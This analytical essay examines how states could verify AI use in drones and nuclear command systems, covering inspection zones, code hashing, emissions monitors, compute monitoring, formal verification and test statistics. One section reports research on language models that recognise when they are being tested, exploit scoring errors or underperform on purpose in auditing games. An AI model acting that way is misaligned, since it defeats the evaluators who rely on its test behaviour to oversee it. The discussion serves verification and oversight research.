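A drone is a collection of subsystems for navigation, fuel, sensors, communications and weapons, and each usually has its own software. Mittelsteadt uses this separation to avoid inspecting all of the drone's software. Many experts had assumed a full inspection was necessary, since any part the inspectors skipped could hide a program that fires the weapon. But no air force would allow one, and the inspectors could not make sense of the trained models anyway. Mittelsteadt compares a drone to an iPhone, which has an AI assistant, Siri, alongside simple programs such as the flashlight. Apple would much sooner show an inspector the flashlight's code than the operating system's.

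The design divides the subsystems into two kinds. A quarantine zone is closed to inspectors, who assume that it contains AI. A verification zone is open, so inspectors can examine its code or hardware and find out where its commands come from. On a drone that must have a human in the loop, the weapons release would be a verification zone, while fuel management could stay closed. The inspectors would trace each input to the weapons release back to its source. If a command can come from a closed zone, an AI could be sending it, and the drone fails the inspection. To pass, the owner has to open enough of the system for inspectors to trace the command from a person to the weapon without passing through a closed zone.

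The simplest way to separate two zones is an air gap, with no connection between them. Where they have to communicate, Mittelsteadt would put a checkpoint between them, a small program that accepts only certain commands from certain sources. For instance, it could accept an order to fire only from the operator's console. Every command has to pass through the checkpoint, so inspectors can concentrate on one short piece of code, which might even be short enough for formal verification. Routing every command through it could slow a drone down, but that would be less of a problem for a short launch order.

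Mittelsteadt uses the term "centaur checkpoints" for checkpoints that could let an AI do part of the job. For example, a navigation AI might be allowed to send target coordinates to the weapon but not the order to fire. That would satisfy a rule against an AI giving the order to fire. But the coordinates determine what the weapon hits, so an operator who approves the shot without checking them leaves an important part of the decision to the AI.

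The design has a more technical weakness where it relies on software to keep the zones apart. Mittelsteadt leaves the operating system uninspected because it is the part that militaries would least like to show. But an operating system generally controls the memory and running of every program on its computer, so it could change what a checkpoint does or bypass it. By his own rule, inspectors would have to assume that an AI might control anything an uninspected operating system controls. A convincing verification zone would therefore need its own computer, with software that inspectors can read in full, including the operating system.

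Opening a few zones reveals less than opening everything, and Mittelsteadt expects engineers to keep their most secret technology out of them. But the open code is the code that guards the weapon, and a rival who has read it will know better how to attack it. He accepts that states may have to give up some cybersecurity in return for arms control. They would also have to redesign their equipment, because the subsystems in today's machines are often too interconnected to separate. He compares this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, but the United States did not finish destroying its chemical weapons until 2023.

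### Looking for AI chips

An owner who refuses to show any code could let inspectors look at the hardware instead. Running a trained model takes a very large number of multiplications. AI chips do these much faster than a general-purpose processor (CPU) because they work on many parts of a calculation at once, use less precise numbers and keep the memory close to the processor. Mittelsteadt reasons that if a weapons subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. He recommends checking for this before any closer inspection.

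He thinks a hardware inspection would give away fewer secrets than reading code, because an inspector cannot work out a chip's design by looking at it. The owner would still reveal which suppliers it depends on and would have to let a rival's technicians near the equipment.

Mittelsteadt relied on a McKinsey forecast that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which he described as a type used only for AI. That period ended in early 2026. Whatever share ASICs have reached, AI hardware has become harder to tell apart from other hardware because manufacturers now build AI circuits into ordinary processors. Many new phones and laptops have a neural processing unit on the main chip, whether or not anyone uses it. Inspectors who found one in a new computer at a command post would learn very little about what the computer does.

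The absence of an AI chip would not prove much either. Mittelsteadt acknowledged that CPUs can run AI, but he expected large, fast machines such as autonomous vehicles to need faster chips. A warning model might not need them. If a model like Northrop Grumman's missile-track filter had 10,000 weights, it would need roughly 10,000 multiplications to judge one track, and an ordinary processor can do billions per second.

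More recent proposals have not solved this problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) leave CPUs and consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and call for more research on whether people could use them to break an agreement. They expect hardware progress and new training methods to move more AI work onto such chips.

Inspectors might do better to ask how much a computer can store and how fast it runs. A decades-old launch console with a few kilobytes of memory cannot hold a language model, although it could hold a very small classifier. This argument gets weaker each time a military replaces old equipment with modern computers.

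### Checking that nobody has changed the code

An inspection shows only what a system contained that day, so Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash at each later visit. Even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash, and it is impractical to recover the code from the hash. In his example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version become a string of 64 characters.

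A matching hash proves that a file has not changed, but not that it works well. If the approved file is a warning model that mistakes sunlight on clouds for missile plumes, the unchanged file will still pass the hash check at every visit.

The inspectors also have to hash the right files. Mittelsteadt writes about a system's code, but a trained model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which engineers usually store separately. The code may be a general program that does arithmetic with whatever weights it loads, so an engineer could install a very different model without changing the code. The system's behaviour also depends on its settings. One might determine how confident the model must be before it reports a missile, and another whether the report goes to an officer first or straight to other computers. A useful record would cover the code, weights, settings and operating system.

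*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses the same problem when one country tests another's model. The testers need to know that the code and weights they examined are the ones in use. One tool for this is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can run approved code without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government. Without such protection, a matching hash would not prove which file the computer is running.

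Honest updates would also cause trouble, because a corrected spelling mistake and an entirely new model both produce a new hash, and inspectors cannot tell from the hash which change was made. A model that engineers regularly retrain, like Northrop's filter, would need another inspection for every version, so this method would suit launch equipment much better.

Mittelsteadt says that inspectors can keep a hash without putting state secrets at risk. That is mostly true of code that nobody else has, but a rival with its own copy of a commercial program could hash that copy, find a match, and learn which version a command post uses and which known flaws it has. The two sides could prevent this by adding secret random data to the code before hashing it. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result, so that nobody has to visit. On launch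 equipment, such a device would reveal the timing of every update and add a transmitter to a system that needs as few connections as possible.

His other method, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot read it. Inspectors could keep a copy and compare it with the program they find at the next inspection. Keeping a copy is riskier than keeping a hash because inspectors could search the working program for weaknesses. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that the best techniques of the time took only about a day to crack.

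### Monitoring electromagnetic emissions

Processors give off faint radio waves in patterns that depend on the instructions they are carrying out. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor to an approved system, recording the patterns its software normally produces, and having the sensor raise an alert when it picks up an unfamiliar one. He argues that the signals from a busy computer are too garbled for anyone to identify its programs. This is an advantage here because inspectors would learn that something had changed without reading any code.

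He bases this on a study of malware. In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) first recorded a clean device as it ran trusted programs, and cut the recording into overlapping snippets a few millionths of a second long. They then recorded the device they wanted to check, replaced each part of its signal with the closest snippet, and measured the mismatch. A large mismatch meant that the device was probably running unfamiliar code.

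Mittelsteadt reports that this method detected malware more than 99% of the time. The study's main figure, over 99.5%, is how often the monitor rated an infected run as more unusual than a clean run, which is slightly different from a detection rate. Random guessing would score 50%. In the main experiment, the researchers ran three small programs about 2,000 times in total and infected 424 of the runs. Nearly all the infections were attacks that encrypted data or flooded a network with traffic, and the monitor detected these almost perfectly.

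Only 22 of the infected runs involved a quiet change to the program's own code, which is the closest to what a treaty inspector would look for. Catching all 22 meant accepting false alarms on up to 1% of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12% for the third. If a launch computer ran its program once a minute, a 1% rate would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

The test conditions were also much easier than those in a command post. The main experiment used a small circuit board with a single processor, and the antenna was at most three meters away. The researchers also tested a syringe pump, a soldering-iron controller and a robotic arm, each run by a simple hobbyist board, and caught every attack without a false alarm. With a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the score for one program was 99.6%, but it fell to 95.2% at ten times and to 67.4% at about three times. A modern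 warning center has many multi-core processors and large programs. Khan and colleagues left multi-core processors to future research and warned that the method would be hard to extend to larger programs.

The biggest difference between the study and an arms inspection is that in an inspection, the government under suspicion would supply the device. The researchers assumed that they had a clean device to learn from and that nobody could tamper with their record of its signals. The sensor also detects change in general, so a security patch could look as suspicious as a secret model. New weights might be harder to notice than either, because the processor would carry out almost the same instructions with different numbers. The study does not come close to supporting Mittelsteadt's view that the method could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

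The emissions are also less harmless than Mittelsteadt suggests. Khan and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers used such signals to extract encryption keys. Militaries shield sensitive electronics to prevent these leaks, but Mittelsteadt's sensor needs a place where no shielding blocks the signals. Equipment that authenticates launch orders handles some of a state's most valuable codes, so militaries would probably be less willing to accept a rival's sensor there than anywhere else.

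### The design applied to a launch path

Suppose the United States and Russia agreed that only a person may send a launch order, and wanted to check this for their land-based missiles. The table shows one hypothetical way they could divide the path from warning to launch, though real systems are more complicated.

| Part of the path | Zone | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, radars and the software that combines their data | Closed | Nothing, so they assume that it contains AI |
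| The leader's briefing and list of options | Closed | Nothing, so they assume that AI helped to prepare it |
| The terminal where staff write and send the order | Open | Whether a program could write or send an order by itself |
| Radio links and relay aircraft | Closed | Nothing about the software that carries the order |
| The equipment that authenticates the order | Open | Whether it rejects every order without valid codes |
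| The crew's switches and the launch equipment | Open | Every input that could start a launch |

The links can stay closed because an AI in a relay station could delay or lose an order but could not forge one without valid codes. The inspection would therefore help with only the "never" half of the "always/never" requirement. It could show that a machine cannot launch the missiles on its own, but not that a genuine order will get through.

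Inspectors would work backward from the missile, tracing every cable, receiver and maintenance port that leads into the launch equipment. They would read the software of any checkpoint and record a hash of it. If all the silos of one type used the same software, the inspectors could later choose a few silos at random and compare their hashes with the record, much like checking a missile's number under New START.

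Perimeter shows why inspectors would have to begin with the missile. The Soviet command rockets could launch missiles by radio, without the missile crews, so inspectors who looked only at the crew's console might wrongly conclude that two officers had to act before anything could launch. If they traced every input to the missile, they would find the radio receiver and ask what could transmit to it, which would lead them to the command rockets and then to the bunker. There they could determine whether the sensors could launch the rockets directly, which satellites could not show.

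Perimeter also shows the danger of a rule that mentions only AI. It used sensors and fixed rules, so an inspector looking for AI chips or trained models would have found nothing wrong, even if the fully automatic version had existed. A requirement that a person originate every launch order would cover both AI and fixed-rule systems.

The codes are the hardest part to inspect. A computer that held valid codes and could use them could send an order that passed every check at the silo. Inspectors would have to confirm that no computer at the command post could do this, without seeing the codes. The host could load dummy codes for the visit and show that the terminal does nothing until two people enter them. The inspectors would then have to trust that the host restored the same arrangement after they left.

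If this design worked, the inspectors could report that no AI can send the order. Other states would have far better evidence than they do today that a country was keeping the narrow promise made by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. But the inspectors would have learned nothing about the software that shaped the warning on the leader's screen. If a model mistook a satellite launch for an attack and the president believed the warning, the crews could receive a genuine order even though every open zone had worked as it should.

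Extending the open zones to the warning system would not solve this. A system fails Mittelsteadt's test if a command could come from a closed zone, and the warning on the leader's screen depends on satellites, radars and intelligence software that no government is likely to open. Almost any modern warning system would therefore fail, regardless of how well its AI worked.

Target data raise a similar problem closer to the launch. Someone has to load the data into the missile, and a checkpoint could accept the file while blocking any launch order. AI planning software could then have chosen the targets even though a person sent the order. Inspectors could not settle whether that counts as human control, because the answer depends on the wording of the pledge.

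American plans may also make the zones harder to separate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to connect the armed services' sensors and commanders and use AI to help interpret the data. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. The launch equipment could remain isolated, but the Pentagon would have to make that a design requirement from the start.

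### Monitoring computing power

Most recent technical work on verifying AI agreements focuses instead on chips. Training a leading model requires thousands of expensive chips, so researchers propose to find them and monitor how their owners use them. It is unclear whether this would reveal anything about a small computer in a nuclear command bunker.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check advanced AI chips. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The plan covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The researchers deliberately leave out most smaller uses, partly because monitoring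 them would be more intrusive. When they discuss limits on military models, they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

Their methods based on people would be ready soonest, but they doubt these would work well on small projects, where few people need to know the secret. Two of their other methods, chip security features and devices that intercept data, might reveal small-scale use of a leading model, but inspectors would first have to know where the chips are.

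Finding small groups of chips is very difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a computing site by how many Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would match its computing power. A site equal to 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

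A stricter agreement would not help much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites, and would monitor any training run of more than 10²² calculations. But it is meant to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, and it explicitly exempts safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

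By a rough estimate, a warning model could fall far below these limits. Training a simple network takes about six calculations per weight for each training example. A model with a million weights trained on ten million examples would need about 6 × 10¹³ calculations, less than a hundred-millionth of the monitoring threshold. Even if the real figure were a thousand times higher, a single H100 could finish the training in an hour. A command post could run the trained model on an ordinary computer.

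Monitoring would detect the training of a large language model, but inspectors at the data center might learn everything about that training without learning that a planning staff had a copy of the model.

The proposal closest to nuclear command comes from a June 2026 position paper by Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They call for infrastructure to monitor and verify how much computing power participating countries use to develop military AI. They argue that limiting this to military AI would avoid much of the harm to innovation and privacy that broader controls could cause. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely linked to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally, and they ask researchers to test this.

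The hypothesis may hold for large models that help plan a war. It seems much less likely to hold for a missile-track filter, where a small model trained on bad data could be more dangerous than a large, well-tested one. The proposal also concerns the development of military AI, so it might not reveal where a military later installed a finished model. As it stands, the proposal does not cover small, isolated launch or warning computers.

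Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying AI with a problem inspectors solved under the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable physical signature to measure. The two authors also acknowledge that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

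Even for large data centers, much of the technology is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that securely count their own calculations could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Software that recognizes AI training from signs such as power use has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Ansari thinks that governments should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than wait for equipment that nobody can tamper with.

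That standard would be useful for launch equipment too. A seal on a cabinet works just as well whether the computer inside has one processor or a thousand. Scher and Thiergart also find that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit a short list of launch facilities, though not every office that might run a small model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a method that partly resembles Mittelsteadt's checkpoints. It would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. The paper does not cover undeclared computers or address which uses an agreement should allow. A similar recorder on the cable into a silo's launch equipment would have little to store, since launch orders are short. But its owner would have to be sure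 that nobody could recover the launch codes from the recordings.

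## Testing a warning model whose workings cannot be read

Suppose the United States let Russian inspectors into a warning center and gave them full access to a model trained to detect incoming missiles from satellite readings, including its code, weights, training data and a computer to run it on. Mittelsteadt designed his inspections assuming that no government would offer this much. Even with this access, both the inspectors and the engineers who built the model would struggle to find out how often it is wrong.

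### What the weights show

A model of this kind is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. An inspector who opened the file might find that the weight between two units is −0.37, but that number means nothing by itself because its effect depends on thousands of others. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and the network may spread one idea, such as a rising plume, over many units.

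Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these sums are doing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the field and finds that understanding of models has lagged behind what they can do. It explains that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Researchers have explained how language models produce some simple behaviors. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then says that John gave a drink to someone, a language model will predict that the recipient is Mary. Researchers have traced how parts of a model detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence for the field in narrow, well-defined behaviors like this. An inspector needs a much broader understanding of a warning model, because finding the part that detects plumes would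 not rule out a false alarm caused by another part. Some leading researchers have also lowered their aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to practical work that it can test on today's models.

The nearest thing to an inspection is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask others to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found that a model was secretly trying to exploit errors in its scoring. In another game, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose. But in these games the organizers had planted the flaws, and the auditors knew there was something to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools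 which help with planted behaviors may not help as much with those that arise naturally. A warning model that mistakes sunlight for missiles would have a flaw that arose naturally, and nobody would know to look for it.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

Formal verification is a way to prove a fact about the model's outputs without explaining how its weights produce them.

A toy warning model has two inputs, brightness and flicker. It doubles the brightness, subtracts the flicker and reports a missile if the result is above 5. A brightness of 4 and a flicker of 1 give 7, so it reports a missile. Sensors are never exact, so the inspectors ask whether an error of up to 0.5 in each reading could cancel the report. The worst case is a brightness of 3.5 and a flicker of 1.5, which gives 5.5, so no error of that size can cancel it. This calculation covers infinitely many possible readings,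 which no series of tests could do. If the errors can be as large as 1, the worst case gives 4, and the inspectors have found a counterexample in which the model no longer reports a missile.

This property is called local robustness, meaning that no change to the input below a set size flips the output. It is much harder to prove for a real network, because each unit can pass on either its total or zero. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, each with its own formula.

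Verifiers therefore carry a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how this shortcut can produce too wide a range. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One unit adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds those two results, the shortcut gives a range of −4 to 4, but the second input cancels out, so the true range is −2 to 2. The shortcut can therefore fail to prove that a model is safe when it is, though it never proves anything false. A complete method splits the problem into cases until it reaches a definite answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Searching for a bad input and finding none does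 not show that the model is safe, because the search proves nothing about the inputs nobody tried (*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

The tools have improved a great deal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Competitors vote on which problems go into that track, so this 94% does not predict how well the tools would work on military software. The networks had from about 100 to 138 million weights. The largest was an image classifier, and its problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports provable robustness for image models with billions of weights, but its designers built them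 for that purpose.

The competition's closest match to a warning model is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 weights. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes for each check. A missile filter that works from a few features, as Northrop Grumman's does, could be about this size, so inspectors with full access could probably verify simple properties of it.

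A military that insisted on a warning model whose answers could be proved stable might have to accept one that was wrong more often. On a standard collection of small photographs, one network in the competition classified 83.5% correctly, but a verifier could prove the answer stable for only 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and its answer could be proved stable for 35.5%.

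The verifiers also make mistakes. The program that finished fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that others can check. That would suit arms control, because Russian inspectors could check an American proof with their own program.

### What a proof leaves out

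Local robustness means that a model's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model misclassifies a sunlit cloud as a missile, a verifier may prove that it will keep doing so under small changes to the image.

Proving that the answers are correct requires a precise definition of "correct". In *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics at MIT, compares formal verification to designing a bridge. Engineers write down the load the bridge must carry, model the steel and the foundations, and prove that the design is strong enough, rather than piling weight onto the finished bridge until it collapses. The proof fails if they misjudged the steel or forgot about earthquakes.

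Fishberg sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 into levels. The lowest is classical signal processing with preset thresholds, followed by trained models that look for more complex patterns in the same sensor data. He thinks formal verification can give strong guarantees for those models because they work with measurable quantities. Language models that summarize intelligence or recommend strategies are at a higher level. He does not expect comparable guarantees for them, since nobody can write a formula for a fair summary.

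He seems too hopeful about the sensor models. For ACAS Xu, the positions and speeds of two aircraft largely determine which turns are safe, so engineers can write the requirement down. No such formula exists for deciding whether a hot spot is a missile, and a military that had one would have little need for a trained model. Inspectors could still prove that the model follows narrower rules, such as never reporting a launch when the heat stays below a certain level, or never becoming less confident when the signal gets stronger. These proofs would rule out some absurd mistakes, but the difficult cases would still need testing.

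### How many tests would be enough

If a model passes every test, statisticians can still calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

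The table applies this to a model that judges once a minute whether an attack is under way.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | False alarms the model could still produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | About 4 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | About 3 every two years |
| 158 million | 1.9 in 100 million | 1 a century |

A century contains about 52.6 million minutes, and three times that is 158 million. A fast computer might process that many readings in a day, but someone would first have to record 300 years of satellite data. Fishberg makes a similar estimate for self-driving cars. Human drivers cause roughly one death per million hours, so proving a car 1,000 times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years. Any change to the software would restart the count, as would each retraining of a model like Northrop's.

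The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Ten readings taken during ten minutes of the same solar glare are closer to one trial than to ten. Several satellites would collect data faster, but if they observe the same clouds, their readings are not independent either.

Missed attacks are even harder to test for. To show that a model would miss fewer than one attack in 1,000, the inspectors would need about 3,000 representative examples of attacks, and nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Missile tests and space launches provide data on single rockets, but not on hundreds launched at once while an enemy tries to blind the sensors. Developers can simulate an attack, but a model may learn quirks of the simulator that do not exist in reality. American and Russian inspectors would also have to agree on whose simulation of a Russian attack to use.

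Even with enough data, they would have to choose which kind of error to measure. Suppose the model detects 99% of real missiles and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. In a region where 100 of every 1,000 tracks are missiles, it raises 108 alarms, and 99 of them are right. In a region where only 10 of every 1,000 are missiles, about half its alarms are wrong. Fishberg cites a theorem showing that an imperfect model cannot score the same on every error measure in two groups if the event it detects is more common in one of them. A government could therefore truthfully quote whichever measure made its model look best.

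A joint test would also reveal secrets on both sides. Inspectors who brought their own recordings would reveal what their satellites can see, and the host would reveal its model's blind spots.

### Two alarms that a test could have missed

On November 9, 1979, data from a training tape reached NORAD's live warning system and set off a false alarm. Better testing would not solve this problem. Testers giving the tape to a model would have marked "attack" as the right answer, but when the same data appeared on the live system, the right answer was "no attack". A formal proof would not have helped either, since it would have confirmed that "attack" was a very stable answer. Because the fault was in the source of the data, inspectors would have to examine how exercise data can reach the live system.

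On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. According to the usual explanation, sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like missile engines. The fault was in recognizing the signal, so testing could in principle have found it. But that angle occurs only at certain times of day and year, and a test run in the wrong months could have produced a huge number of correct answers without ever including it. The 3/n bound on the error rate would have been very low, but it would have applied only to those months.

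Petrov had little reason to trust the computer, which was new, and he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. That doubt did not come from the satellite's picture of hot spots. The Soviet system was safer that night partly because an officer had information that the computer lacked, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models add another difficulty because many can distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

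The exact scores depend on the method. The choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, and the models rated transcripts written by Claude as more lifelike than others. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. But other research that Li and colleagues review suggests that some do. Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Several groups have also changed how safely a model behaved by altering the internal signals linked to this awareness.

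Removing obvious signs of a test may not stop a model from recognizing it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that small language models react mostly to a few telltale phrases, while models approaching 12 billion weights reason more about the situation. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell whether a prompt came from a test or from real use by examining the internal activity of any of the six models they studied.

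This problem does not affect a missile-track filter, which cannot recognize that it is being tested. It could affect AI agents and language models that summarize intelligence, draft plans or suggest courses of action. These are mostly the supporting systems outside formal NC3 that Shanahan worries about.

An arms inspection would be unusually easy for a model to recognize because inspectors would have to use invented crises. The model might then give more cautious advice than it would in wartime. It might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise, since nuclear crises are so rare and exercises so common. Li and colleagues note that models may behave badly when their actions appear to have no consequences. Nobody has shown this happening in a military system, but a test could hardly rule it out.

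With access to the weights, inspectors could look for the internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it and see whether the model's advice changed. This is one of the more promising uses of interpretability for an inspection because inspectors would not need to understand the whole model.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on how much risk is acceptable rather than keep arguing about the human's place in the decision process. They give the example of keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

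Saltini and Pan take the idea of a numerical limit from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to list the safety features that every reactor had to have. In 1975 they began to estimate the probability of accidents, and by 1986 they had set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. The regulator explains this approach with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, where the maker can decide whether to use a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think the approach suits NC3 because nuclear-armed states will use AI in different ways, and the technology will keep changing. The same limit would also apply to systems that use older technology, such as floppy disks.

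Analysts estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows an initial mistake through each safeguard that might stop it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Separate sensors | Sensors that share a data source |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports an attack that is not happening | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Other systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Officers fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
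| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 200,000 a year |

This is more informative than a promise to keep a human in the loop, since both systems have a human in the loop and the second is 50 times as dangerous. It would also direct engineers to the shared data source. Working through the tree could therefore make a country safer even if no other government saw it.

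Checking another country's tree would be much harder. A foreign government could check the multiplication, but each number depends on secrets. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines an American instruction on testing nuclear weapons and their command links, notes that the performance figures are classified. It adds that outsiders know little about how the military assesses AI's reliability, and that the official methods may overstate how well NC3 would work in a war. A rival would therefore have reason to doubt the figures even if the United States published them.

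Some of the numbers may be impossible to know, since no experiment can measure how often a president would believe a false warning. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organizational failures are hard to quantify and that states may be unable to estimate the total risk with confidence. They still think states should try, because the attempt would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They also argue that a broad safety goal is more practical than detailed rules about AI, which would be extremely hard to verify. A broad goal is easier to agree on and apply. However, the reactor regulators they cite as a model can demand a plant's designs and records, and no state has that power over a rival's nuclear command.

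The historical record is far too short to show that the risk of an accidental launch is below the limit that Saltini and Pan suggest. Nine states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, and none has launched one by accident. If each of those years counts as an independent trial, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the risk of about 0.6% a year for each state, which is 60,000 times the suggested limit.

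## Confidence-building measures proposed between states

No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival test its warning software soon, so many specialists propose less intrusive measures. A government could publish a policy, answer a hotline or keep its drones away from foreign submarines without letting inspectors into its nuclear sites. Most of these steps would prove little about the AI in its command systems, and a dishonest government could fake some of them with little effort. A few could still help by stopping a false alarm from escalating into war.

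### What American officials and AI researchers proposed

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the longest lists of confidence-building measures. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the work, which the Institute for Security and Technology based on roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise. Participants included AI researchers from industry and senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office. In the exercise, they played national security advisers in a crisis involving four fictional countries. AI use was limited at first, and later rounds added software for merging data, decision support and finally targeting. Players also faced a rival that was catching up and attacks on their decision-support software.

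The players trusted human sources more than AI, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. But AI researchers were in the room asking technical questions, and Wehsener and colleagues think that officials without that background would probably have behaved very differently. Some players wanted to leave the AI running during the crisis to measure its accuracy. Another suggestion was to tell the rival that the systems were still in research and development. The rival could not have checked this claim, which would have been at best half true of systems switched on in a crisis.

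These discussions produced four groups of measures: limits on AI in weapons and command systems, common standards for safe and responsible use, better communication in a crisis, and education and shared knowledge. An appendix arranges the measures on 12 scales, each running from a step that takes little effort or foreign cooperation to one that takes a lot. The communication scale starts with an American ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon and ends with the US president discussing the incident with the Russian and Chinese leaders on a shared hotline. The scale for AI in NC3 goes from a general's public statement that the United States would not build an AI version of the Dead Hand to an agreement signed by countries with nuclear weapons.

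The scales rate measures by effort and cooperation, which are poor guides to how much evidence a measure would provide. A signed agreement could give outsiders no more evidence about a rival's software than the general's statement did, although a government would probably face worse consequences for breaking it. Only one of the 12 examples at the demanding end includes compliance inspections, and it concerns standards for testing AI. The discussions also took place without Russia and China, which Wehsener and colleagues say had largely avoided talking about the subject.

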